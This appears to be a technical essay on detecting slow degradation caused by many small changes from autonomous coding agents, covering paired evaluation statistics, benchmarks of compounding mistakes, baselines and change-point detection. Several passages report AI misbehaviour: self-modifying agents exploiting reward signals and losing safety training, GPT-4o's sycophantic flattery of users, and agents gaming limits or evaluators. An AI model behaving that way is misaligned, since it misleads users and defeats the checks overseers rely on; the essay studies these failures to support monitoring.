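# Detecting slow degradation from many small changes made by an autonomous agent

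## Why checking each change misses the accumulated harm

Slow degradation is a decline in how well a system works, caused by many changes that are each too small to fail a test. Software engineers have dealt with it for decades, but it has become more pressing because autonomous agents, programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now make many of the changes, and make them quickly. Every test for harm has some noise, and a change that causes a loss much smaller than the noise usually passes. If an agent keeps making such changes, the losses add up while every test result looks fine.

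An agent can change more than program code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that update their own memory, skills, tools, architecture or model parameters, and keep those updates after the interaction that produced them. Many systems leave the model unchanged and edit its harness, the surrounding software that assembles prompts, runs tools and selects what the model reads. An *agent change* is any single modification that an agent makes and keeps, whether to code, prompts, memory, tools or settings.

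The usual routine is to propose a change, test it, and keep it if it passes. Yang and Xu (2026) built a small version of this routine in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm and may change only its written rules about how to act and facts about the robot's body. A language model reads the failed episodes and drafts new rules and facts. An automatic filter rejects drafts that break fixed constraints, such as a ban on numbers in rules. The current text and the draft then each run three times on the same validation tasks, and the draft replaces the current text if it passes at least three more episodes and is no less safe. This comparison is a *per-change test*, which checks a single change by itself before it is accepted.

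Small gains add up when an agent keeps making changes. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days on training a small language model and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Small losses add up in the same way. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a paper on self-evolving codebases, calls this risk "quality drift". Each round of changes passes its own tests, but without continuous measurement nobody knows whether the changes together help or harm.

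### A running example

Suppose an agent merges 10 changes a day, which is a realistic pace. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote all the code for an internal product and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (bundles of proposed edits) in five months, with human review optional. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 2.8 and 34 commits a day in five open-source harness projects.

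Each night the operators draw 1,600 fresh tasks and run each one on both the current version of the system and the *reference version*, an earlier version they have frozen and kept in working order. Both start out succeeding on about 80% of tasks, and the operators watch the difference between their success rates.

Suppose each change lowers the success rate by 0.002 percentage points, which is one extra failure in 50,000 tasks. At ten changes a day, the success rate falls by 0.02 points a day and 7.3 points over a year (3,650 changes), so the failure rate rises from one task in five to more than one in four.

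A success rate measured on 1,600 tasks depends partly on luck, both in which tasks are drawn and in how the version happens to perform on them. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. For one version with success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.8 × 0.2/1,600), or 1 percentage point. The difference between two versions includes the noise from both, so its standard error would be about 1.4 points if they ran on separate sets of tasks. Running both on the same tasks reduces it, because a task that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels in the subtraction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for such paired comparisons. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired results, the standard error is √(1² + 1² − 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 1), or 1 point.

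A correlation of 0.5 is close to what real evaluations show. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually near p(1 − p), the variance of one model alone. When both models have the same success rate, a correlation of 0.5 gives exactly this variance.

### What it would take to detect one change

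By a common rule of thumb, a difference counts as real once it exceeds two standard errors. For a loss of 0.002 points to meet that threshold, the standard error would have to shrink to 0.001 points, a thousandth of the nightly run's. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so testing one change would take a million times as many tasks, or 1.6 billion paired tasks. At 1,600 a night, that would take about 2,700 years, and the agent would merge another ten million changes in that time.

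Even then, the test detects a true loss of exactly two standard errors only half the time, because noise is as likely to push the measured loss below the threshold as above it. The probability that a test detects a loss of a given size is its *power*, and researchers commonly plan for 80%. Miller's sample-size formula multiplies the variance of a single paired difference (0.16 here) by (1.96 + 0.84)² and divides by the square of the loss. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% rate of false positives and the 0.84 to 80% power. For one change, the formula gives about 3.1 billion paired tasks.

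| Changes taken together | Total loss (points) | Paired tasks for 50% power | Paired tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.6 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 10 (one day) | 0.02 | 16 million | 31 million |
| 300 (30 days) | 0.6 | 18,000 | 35,000 |
| 3,650 (one year) | 7.3 | 120 | 240 |

The total loss grows in proportion to the number of changes, and the number of tasks needed to detect a loss is inversely proportional to the square of that loss. Detecting the loss from a year's changes therefore takes about 13 million times fewer tasks than detecting the loss from one change. A single night's run is more than enough to detect the year's loss of 7.3 points, which is over seven standard errors.

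In some fields, engineers can detect very small changes by making their measurements less noisy. The developers of the SQLite database count CPU cycles with a tool whose results repeat to seven or more significant digits, whereas ordinary running times scarcely repeat beyond the first. This lets them confirm improvements of 0.05% one at a time, and between 2008 and 2025 they cut the cycle count on a standard workload to about 29% of its starting level. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta catches increases in CPU use as small as 0.005% by measuring individual subroutines across huge numbers of servers, which lowers the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

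Success rates on open-ended tasks are much noisier. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran identical coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. They estimate that detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gain takes four times as many, about 36. Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces the noise. In one of Wang's examples, 36 attempts per question cut the standard error to about a quarter. If the running example behaved the same way, it would need about 90 million tasks instead of 1.6 billion, but at 36 attempts per task, the total number of attempts would roughly double.

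### False alarms and missed detections

Suppose the operators give every change its own 1,600-task test anyway, and reject a change if it scores more than 2 points below the version without it. They might reject a harmless change, which is a *false alarm* (Type I error), or accept a harmful one, which is a *missed detection* (Type II error). The test's power is one minus the probability of a missed detection.

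With this threshold, the test rejects 2.28% of harmless changes because of noise alone, which at 10 changes a day means a false alarm every four or five days. It rejects 2.29% of changes that lower the true score by 0.002 points. A stricter rule that rejects any change with a lower measured score would reject 50% of the harmless changes and 50.08% of the harmful ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and no threshold separates the two groups when the loss is this small. The original test does detect large losses, rejecting 84% of changes that lower the true score by 3 points.

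Rules that demand an improvement have the same weakness. Under Yang and Xu's rule, which requires three extra passes, a change with no real effect still gets through about 28% of the time. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, using a pool of 100 skills (written instructions for an agent) whose true quality they had estimated from many further runs. When they compared two skills by running each once and choosing the higher score, they picked the better skill 49.7% of the time. Harmful skills made up 30.5% of the pool and an estimated 62.1% of those accepted, though the second figure is so uncertain that selection may have been no worse than choosing at random.

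Over whole sequences of changes, the scores the loop used to make its decisions rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues re-measured the same versions with eight runs per task instead of one, the results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. A rule that keeps whichever version scored higher selects for lucky results in every round. These experiments used a single benchmark of command-line tasks and very few runs per decision, so they do not establish that every acceptance test is no better than chance. But they show that an agent's changes can keep passing tests while the system makes no progress or gets worse.

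### Three patterns of harm

Assuming an equal loss from every change is a simplification, because real changes help or hurt by varying amounts. The total can still fall by 7 points in a year if changes are slightly harmful on average. Suppose their effects have a mean of −0.002 points and a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 3,650 changes, the variation largely cancels out, moving the total by about 3 points in either direction, while the average loss adds up to 7.3 points. Agents can produce such a harmful average for ordinary reasons. Lopopolo notes that they copy the patterns already in a codebase, including poor ones, and that this "inevitably leads to drift."

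When harm is spread across many small changes, no single change causes much of it. Undoing any one of them recovers almost nothing, so the operators have to undo many or go back to an earlier version.

In another pattern, a single change does all the damage. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a new release of the debugger GDB that stopped working with Zeller's own software. About 178,000 lines had changed between the releases, and an automated search traced the failure to one change within a few hours. A change that lowers the score by 7 points would almost never pass a 1,600-task test by chance. If it does pass, the test tasks probably never exercised what it broke. Smaller harmful changes can pass by chance, since a change that lowers the score by 1 point fails the 2-point threshold only about 16% of the time.

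Changes can also be harmless singly and harmful together. Zeller calls this interference and says it happens often when developers merge work done in parallel. For example, two agents may start from the same version and each make a change that passes against it, but nobody tests the two changes together. Zeller works through an artificial case in which a failure appears only when all eight changes in a set are present. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a real case, in which a prompt instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes." Testing every combination is impractical because 3,650 changes form 6.7 million pairs alone. Testing each change on top of everything merged so far helps because the loss appears when the last change in the combination arrives, but the test then attributes the whole loss to that change, which may be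 no more at fault than the others.

### A sudden drop and a gradual slide

These patterns look different in the nightly results. A single damaging change, or the last change in a harmful combination, causes a sudden, lasting drop. The difference from the reference version hovers around zero until one night it falls to, for example, around −2 points and stays there. Harm spread evenly across many changes causes a gradual decline of 0.02 points a night, which takes 50 nights to reach the standard error of one point. With that much noise, however, several moderately damaging changes a few weeks apart look much like a gradual decline.

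Whether quality drops suddenly or slides gradually affects which test raises the alarm soonest. The standard tool for a lasting drop is the cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which adds up the evidence night by night. A slide gives weak evidence at first, and it has no starting date to narrow the search for causes. It is also hard to see in the most natural comparison, tonight's version against last night's. A sudden drop shows up there once, while a slide shows up as 0.02 points every night, and confirming even one such step would take 16 million paired tasks. If each version is instead compared with a frozen reference version, the gap keeps widening until it is plain.

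Catching this kind of harm therefore involves several tasks, roughly in order. The operators must choose what to measure and which version to compare it with. They need a rule for approving changes whose individual effects they cannot measure. Some harm will get past any such rule, so they must also monitor the cumulative effect for sudden drops and gradual declines, with alarms rare enough that people still act on them. After an alarm, they must work out which changes caused the loss and how much each contributed, a step called *attribution*. These safeguards must also withstand gaming, since an agent that optimizes against a limit can satisfy it while the system gets worse. Finally, the operators must decide when to roll back to an earlier version and whether a metric alone should be able to trigger the rollback.

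## Evidence that small changes add up to harm

Agents fail more often over a long series of tasks than on a single one, but that alone does not show that their changes add up to harm. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks, each independent of the others, will complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. One serious early mistake can also make later tasks fail. Showing that harm accumulates requires giving the same agent the same task on clean code and on code that contains its own earlier changes. The agent must do worse on the code it has changed, and the gap must widen as it makes more changes.

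Three benchmarks from 2026 make this comparison, and in all three, earlier mistakes make later work worse. Most of those mistakes are large enough for a suitable test to catch individually. The experiments therefore don't cover the running example, in which hundreds of changes each do too little damage to measure.

### Mistakes that later work inherits

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, assembled 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects and ran ten models on them. Each request starts a new conversation with the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent never sees the results, and the next request follows even if the submission failed. The agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, but after a chain of 20, the code passes all the hidden tests only 51% of the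 time.

Much of that drop is ordinary compounding. Only 39% of chains run from start to finish without a failed request or a broken earlier test, which is about what a constant failure rate of 3% to 6% per request would produce. The evidence of accumulation comes from what happens after a mistake. A request that starts from broken code fails about twice as often as one that starts from clean code, and 9 to 19 points more often than the same request on the developers' own code. Success also falls as the failures pile up:

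| Model | No earlier failures | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |

Harder projects accumulate more failures, so difficulty probably explains part of the decline from left to right, but it cannot explain the gap on identical requests. Cuadron and Gupta also intervened after each failed request by telling the agent only that verification had failed and allowing it one repair. Mistakes that the agent repaired no longer hurt later requests, and chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains with a broken test by 3 to 9 percentage points.

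In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a paired comparison on 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python repositories. Five coding systems, each with two different models, did the second and third tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once on code containing their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on code containing their own patches (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third, where the code contained two agent changes instead of one. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so luck between runs does not account for the loss.

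In one of their cases, an agent's first change split the input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests. The agent reused this faulty logic on the next task and failed again, but it solved that task when it started from the developers' patch instead of its own.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences longer than three tasks. It contains 98 development goals in seven repositories, with 9 to 23 goals in each. The score combines recall (the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass) with precision (among tests whose result changed, the share that went from failing to passing). Models that score above 80% when every goal starts from the developers' code reach at most 38% when they build on their own earlier code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the first setting and 21.1% in the second.

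The gap widened as the work went on. Agents added new features at a nearly steady pace, but they kept breaking old ones and seldom repaired them. In this experiment the agent worked through a repository in one long session, so some of the loss could come from trouble managing its context. But when Deng and colleagues traced individual failing tests for Claude Opus 4.6, failures inherited from earlier goals made up a growing share of the total in the later stages.

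Agents might leave behind code that does the wrong thing, or code that works but is awkward to build on. Pan and colleagues separated these two problems. In 68% of the later tasks, the agent's starting code already failed tests from earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of those tasks ended with every test passing. Where the inherited code passed its earlier tests, agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.1). The BOBA experiments gave similar results over longer chains. Agent-written code that had passed verification was within 4 points of human code as a base for the next request, though slightly behind it for all three models in the table above.

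The harm in these benchmarks comes mainly from mistakes that go undetected because the agent's own tests do not exercise the broken behaviour. Asking an agent to review the code hardly helps. In the BOBA experiments, agents judging whether an implementation was correct were right 53% of the time. An undetected mistake is different from a loss too small to distinguish from statistical noise, but it can cause a loss that small. If an agent breaks a feature that one task in 50,000 depends on, the overall success rate falls by 0.002 percentage points, which is the loss per change in the running example. A slow decline in the overall success rate could therefore consist largely of such mistakes.

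A fourth benchmark, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found frequent breakage but weaker evidence that it accumulates. It tested 20 models on 100 tasks, each covering an average of 233 days of a real project's history. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent edits the code, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. Most models caused at least one *regression*, a change that makes a previously passing test fail, in more than three quarters of the tasks. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would give. For 11 of the 20 models, each regression also affected fewer tests in later rounds. Later rounds would be harder even if the code stayed clean, because easy requirements get done first, and the experiment has no clean-code comparison to separate this effect from that of degraded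 code.

### Code that grows more tangled

Tests check what code does, but code can get worse without its behaviour changing immediately. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program from scratch and then extend it as new requirements arrived. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with 3 to 8 stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent sees only a description of the required behaviour.

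They tracked two measures of the code itself. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they weighted each function by its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length, then took the share of the total weight in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

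Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

Some of this would happen to any program that grows from nothing, so Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with the histories of 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Erosion rose in 53% of those repositories. It rose about five times faster per stage in the agents' programs than per sampled commit in the human ones. That ratio is only a rough guide, because a stage and a commit are different amounts of work and the human projects were mostly much larger and older. It is still fairly clear that agents put new logic into existing functions more than human developers do.

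It is less clear whether the tangled code does harm. The core tests passed at 64.6% of stages at the start and 35.5% at the end, but the later requirements may be harder, and nobody ran them on clean code for comparison. Pan and colleagues measured six properties of working agent code, including complexity and size, and found none that made the next task fail, though simpler changes were associated with more successes on the next task. However, their tasks followed at most two agent changes, and the typical developer patch was 17 lines. Tangled code might take much longer to cause trouble.

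Instructions can improve the code's initial quality. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut average erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, and verbosity by 28% to 36%. Quality still declined from there in most cases. The one exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish with this prompt. The tidier code was no more correct, and across three models the share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

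### Whether newer models change the picture

Newer models make fewer mistakes that can carry over into later work. Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones. In the BOBA experiments, chain completion rose from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 62% for Opus 5 and 67% for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models improved less, from 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8 broke a passing test in 42% of chains, compared with 23% for Opus 5.5.

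The mistakes that better models still make reduce their later performance, as Opus 5.5's 78% success rate after three or more failures shows. In the running example, the agent makes 20 changes in two days, or 10 a day. At that pace, a failure rate of 3% per request, roughly that of Opus 5.5, would mean a missed mistake about every three days. Reviewers and existing tests would catch some of these mistakes in real projects.

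Code structure has improved less consistently. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which scores newer models on the same 36 problems, the highest share of stages with every test passing has risen only from 14.8% (GPT-5.5) to 16.3% (GPT-6 Astra). At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra writes code that is less verbose than the human repositories' average (0.16 against 0.19) but more eroded (0.56 against 0.34). GPT-5.5's erosion is lower, at 0.49. Effort matters as much as the model. Opus 5.5's erosion is 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at the highest. These are averages over all stages, so they don't show whether the newer models' code also declines more slowly.

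### Agents that rewrite their own memory, prompts and tools

An agent that edits itself could decline in the same way, because each edit affects how it makes the next one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-modification that leads to unintended harm. It documents this in agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow, including agents built on leading models. The agents' safety training became less effective. They began to exploit reward signals after deployment, and they created and reused insecure tools. Warnings in the prompt helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

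Self-modification can do damage even without many small changes, because a single insecure tool, once saved, can cause harm every time the agent uses it. The selection experiments by Zeng and colleagues come closer to measuring accumulation because they covered whole sequences of accepted changes. Their results suggest a lack of progress more than a steady decline.

Changes to the harness have a similarly mixed record. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the rapid changes in open-source harnesses do not consistently make the agents better. They connect this to Lehman's much older laws of software evolution, which hold that software in use must keep changing, and that its complexity grows and its quality falls unless someone works to prevent it. Some loops do produce real gains, as Karpathy's training experiments did, but that loop had a precise measure of what it was meant to improve, which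 most agents lack.

Slow decline in self-modifying agents is easy to miss because of how researchers evaluate them. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, most studies use benchmarks designed to measure coding skill, not change in the agent. The problem becomes serious when the same tasks are used to generate changes, choose between them and compute the final score. The score may then rise because of repeated exposure to the evaluator, while performance on new work stays flat or falls.

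### AI-written code in real repositories

Field studies cover far more code than any benchmark, but researchers cannot rerun a project's history with a human in the agent's place. The studies also started late. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites Google's report that generative AI produces 75% of its new code, and notes that almost everything known about the quality of agents' code comes from measurements at or before the merge. Those measurements would miss harm that builds up afterwards.

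*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) summarizes several earlier findings. In one comparison, AI-generated code had 63% more *code smells*, patterns that suggest poor design, than human code. That gap could exist even if nothing accumulated. Another study, which bears more directly on accumulation, found that development sped up for a while, then slowed as complexity and warnings from code-checking tools built up. A third found that when agents reorganize code, they mostly make superficial edits such as changing annotations, while human developers make a wider range of structural improvements. If so, agents do little of the work that Lehman says keeps quality from falling.

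The slowdown is the best field evidence that small problems add up, but it has other possible explanations. A project that suddenly grows faster will become more complex whoever writes the code, and teams that adopt agents may also take on different work. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) sets out a design that could help test these explanations by comparing how debt grows from release to release in agent-driven and human-driven histories.

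How long each problem lasts also matters, since a flaw that developers soon remove cannot accumulate. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checks whether flaws introduced by 302,600 AI-authored commits in 6,299 GitHub repositories are still present in the latest version. A flaw can stay in the code for years without ever affecting a user, so persistence is only indirect evidence of harm.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

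In the best-known case of changes that looked good separately but did harm together, people made the changes, not an autonomous agent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

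OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The company normally tests many small adjustments to training independently, combines them into one model and then evaluates the result. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

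The combined model then generally scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's managers gave the positive results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

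The OpenAI case is limited evidence of accumulation, because it involved a handful of changes in one release and users saw a sudden drop in quality. The explanation is also OpenAI's "early assessment", and OpenAI has not published measurements of the model with each change removed. The case is an example of interference, like the prompt instruction in Claude Code that hurt quality only alongside other changes. It also shows that testing changes together doesn't catch a problem that none of the tests measure. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over behaviour problems even when other metrics look good.

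## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

The nightly comparison in the running example takes four steps:

1. Choose several metrics and fix in advance how to compute each one.
2. Freeze a reference version and keep it runnable.
3. Each night, draw fresh tasks and run both the current version and the reference version on all of them.
4. Record the difference on every task, for every metric.

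One metric is not enough, as OpenAI learned when none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. For a coding agent, operators might track success on new tasks, the share of older tests that still pass, cost and time per task, and a measure of code structure. They also need separate results for each type of task and user, because an average can hide serious harm to a small group. Every extra metric adds a chance of a false alarm, so the list should stay short.

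Freezing a version means saving everything the agent can change, including its prompts, memory and settings. The frozen reference version and the current version must also call exactly the same base model. Otherwise, any difference between them could reflect the change of model as well as the agent's own changes. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computing infrastructure, fixes the model version for each test and excludes vendors' automatic routers, which switch models without notice. A fixed version may not stay available for long. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts five versions of Claude Opus released between February and September 2026. When a provider retires a model, both versions of the agent should move to its replacement on the same night.

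Running both versions on the same night matters because scores also depend on that night's conditions. If the tasks are unusually hard or an outside tool is slow, both versions might drop from 80% to 77%, with no difference between them. Operators who compared that 77% with a reference score of 80% saved in January would see a 3-point loss that the agent did not cause.

The night's conditions cancel exactly only when they affect both versions equally. Suppose the agent has spent months tuning its prompts to one base model. If a new model suits those prompts less well than the plainer ones in the reference version, a gap will open between the versions on the night of the switch. The loss to users is real, but its timing suggests that the switch caused it, rather than the agent's changes that day.

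For the last step, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the mean paired difference with its standard error, a confidence interval, and the correlation between the two versions' results. If the operators keep the result of every task, they can also check whether a few tasks account for the whole difference.

### How much pairing helps

Suppose both versions succeed with probability p, and their results on the same task have correlation r. On n tasks, the variance of the difference between their success rates is

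2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n

Without pairing, r is zero. With p = 0.8 and n = 1,600, this gives:

| Correlation | Standard error (points) | Tasks where results differ | Tasks needed to detect a 1-point loss (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 1.41 | 512 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 256 | 12,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 102 | 5,000 |

Only the tasks on which the versions disagree help show which is better. At a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on about 256 of the 1,600 tasks. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is a coin flip, and 256 coin flips typically leave one side ahead by √256, or 16 tasks, which is the standard error of 1 point when divided by 1,600.

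Two runs of the same version disagree on some tasks. Miller gives an example where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two thirds of the variance then comes from the randomness of single attempts, so two runs of one model correlate at only 1/3. Wang calls this part *prediction noise* and the part from the choice of tasks *data noise*, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger when similar models are compared in pairs.

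When the two versions are nearly identical, a second attempt at the same task adds about as much precision as a first attempt at a new one, but a repeat does not test anything that the existing tasks leave out.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. If the 1,600 tasks come from 50 repositories with 32 tasks each, one bad change to a shared component can make all 32 tasks in a repository fail. Miller recommends computing a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for correlation between results in the same group. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, it was three times the naive standard error. In the running example, a correlation of only 0.05 between the paired differences within a repository would raise the standard error from 1 point to 1.6.

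### Four possible baselines

The operators could compare tonight's version with last night's, with an average of recent nights, with the last release or with a frozen reference version. If the agent loses 0.02 points a day, these baselines give very different pictures:

| Baseline | Largest gap in a year (points) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous night's version | 0.02 | Never shows a slide |
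| Average of the last 30 nights | 0.31 | Follows the slide down |
| Last quarterly release | 1.8 | Returns to zero at each release |
| Frozen reference version | 7.3 | Needs upkeep, and can hide a loss that follows a gain |

A rolling average is less noisy than a single night's score, but it trails the current version by only about two weeks, so the measured gap stops growing at 0.31 points even if the decline continues. Its scores also come from other nights, when the tasks were different. Comparing with the last release suits a company whose customers move from release to release, but it can miss a gradual decline. Four quarterly releases could each lose about 1.8 points, which is less than two standard errors of a nightly run, for a yearly loss of 7.3 points.

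Only a comparison with the frozen reference version shows the whole loss, but someone has to keep that version working as outside tools change. The current version also grows less like the reference, and if the correlation between their scores falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.63 points to 1 point.

A comparison with January's version can miss a decline that follows an improvement. If the agent gains 5 points in spring and loses 3 in autumn, it still scores 2 points above January's version. The operators can freeze a second reference version after a large gain and keep both. They should first confirm the gain on new tasks, because the highest nightly score is probably due partly to luck.

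When a team has to retire an old reference version, they can first run it alongside its successor and add the measured gap to all later results. On 16,000 tasks, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 0.3 points.

### How MongoDB changed its method

The database company MongoDB tried several of these baselines at once. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compared each performance result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release. It raised an alert if the result differed from any of them by more than a set threshold, 10% by default. The comparison with the previous run was meant to catch sudden drops, and the older baselines were meant to catch drift.

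The system was better than having people watch graphs, but a fixed threshold did not suit tests with different amounts of noise. Most tests varied by less than 10% from run to run, but some varied by 20% or more and set off constant alerts. On less noisy tests, the system missed real losses smaller than 10%, or caught them late, when noise pushed the result over the threshold. It then attributed the loss to whichever commit was current that day. Over five months it opened 2,393 tickets, of which 24 (about 1%) led to something useful.

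MongoDB's *Using Change Point Detection to Find Performance Regressions* (2023) lists some fixes that engineers tried, including raising the thresholds for noisy tests and resetting the comparison to the "new normal" after a change in performance. Resetting stops repeated alarms about the same loss, but it also lets the baseline get worse as the software does.

Eventually they decided that they had been solving the wrong problem. They had been checking whether two versions differed by more than 10%, when they wanted to know which commits had changed performance. That is a problem of *change-point detection*, which means finding the moments when a noisy series of measurements shifts. They chose an algorithm called E-Divisive means. It takes a test's recent history, usually 100 to 500 results, and tries every place to cut it in two. For a cut with m results on one side and n on the other, it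 computes

mn/(m + n) × (2 × average distance between the sides − average distance within each side)

where the last term is the sum over both sides. The largest value marks the candidate change point. The algorithm then shuffles the results many times and keeps the candidate only if shuffled histories rarely produce a value as large. It repeats the procedure on each part until nothing significant remains. Because the shuffling uses the test's own results, nobody has to set a threshold in percent for each test.

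In three months of 2019, the new system flagged 178 commits, and 126 of them matched a ticket that the team thought worth tracking. It also reported improvements, but some of these were bugs, such as when the software had become faster because it was skipping an important check.

The method needs at least three results after a change to detect it, and alerts typically came five or six days after the commit. The agent in the running example would merge another 50 or 60 changes in that time. The algorithm also detects steps between level stretches, so it would tend to split a steady degradation into steps at rather arbitrary places.

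MongoDB's series contain no reference version measured alongside the current one, so a change in the cloud provider's machines can look like a change in the software. MongoDB handles this with *canary tests*, workloads whose results should stay constant whatever the developers change. If a canary's result changes, engineers distrust the whole run and repeat it.

### Why tasks wear out

The operators draw fresh tasks each night because changes that passed by luck look good again whenever the same tasks are reused.

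Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 *holdout* examples, which an analyst sets aside for checking results. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen at random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new examples. They selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the same holdout examples was over 63%.

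Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the holdout set. If the training and holdout scores differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions this way, provided that few of them expose overfitting. In the experiment above, Thresholdout eliminated the false result.

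*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a margin, which in the practical version is one standard error of the paired difference. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

On an ordinary leaderboard with n test examples, a team that makes k submissions can inflate its score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The team submits random answers, keeps the submissions that beat chance, and takes a majority vote among them. The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k/n)^(1/3), which barely increases with the number of submissions. Within six months, an agent that submits 10 changes a day to a fixed set of 1,600 tasks would make more submissions than there are tasks.

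Overfitting on this scale does not always occur. Blum and Hardt found little of it in 1,785 submissions to a real competition. They suggest that people who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule. An automated loop that keeps every tiny apparent gain, like those Zeng and colleagues tested, does not follow that rule.

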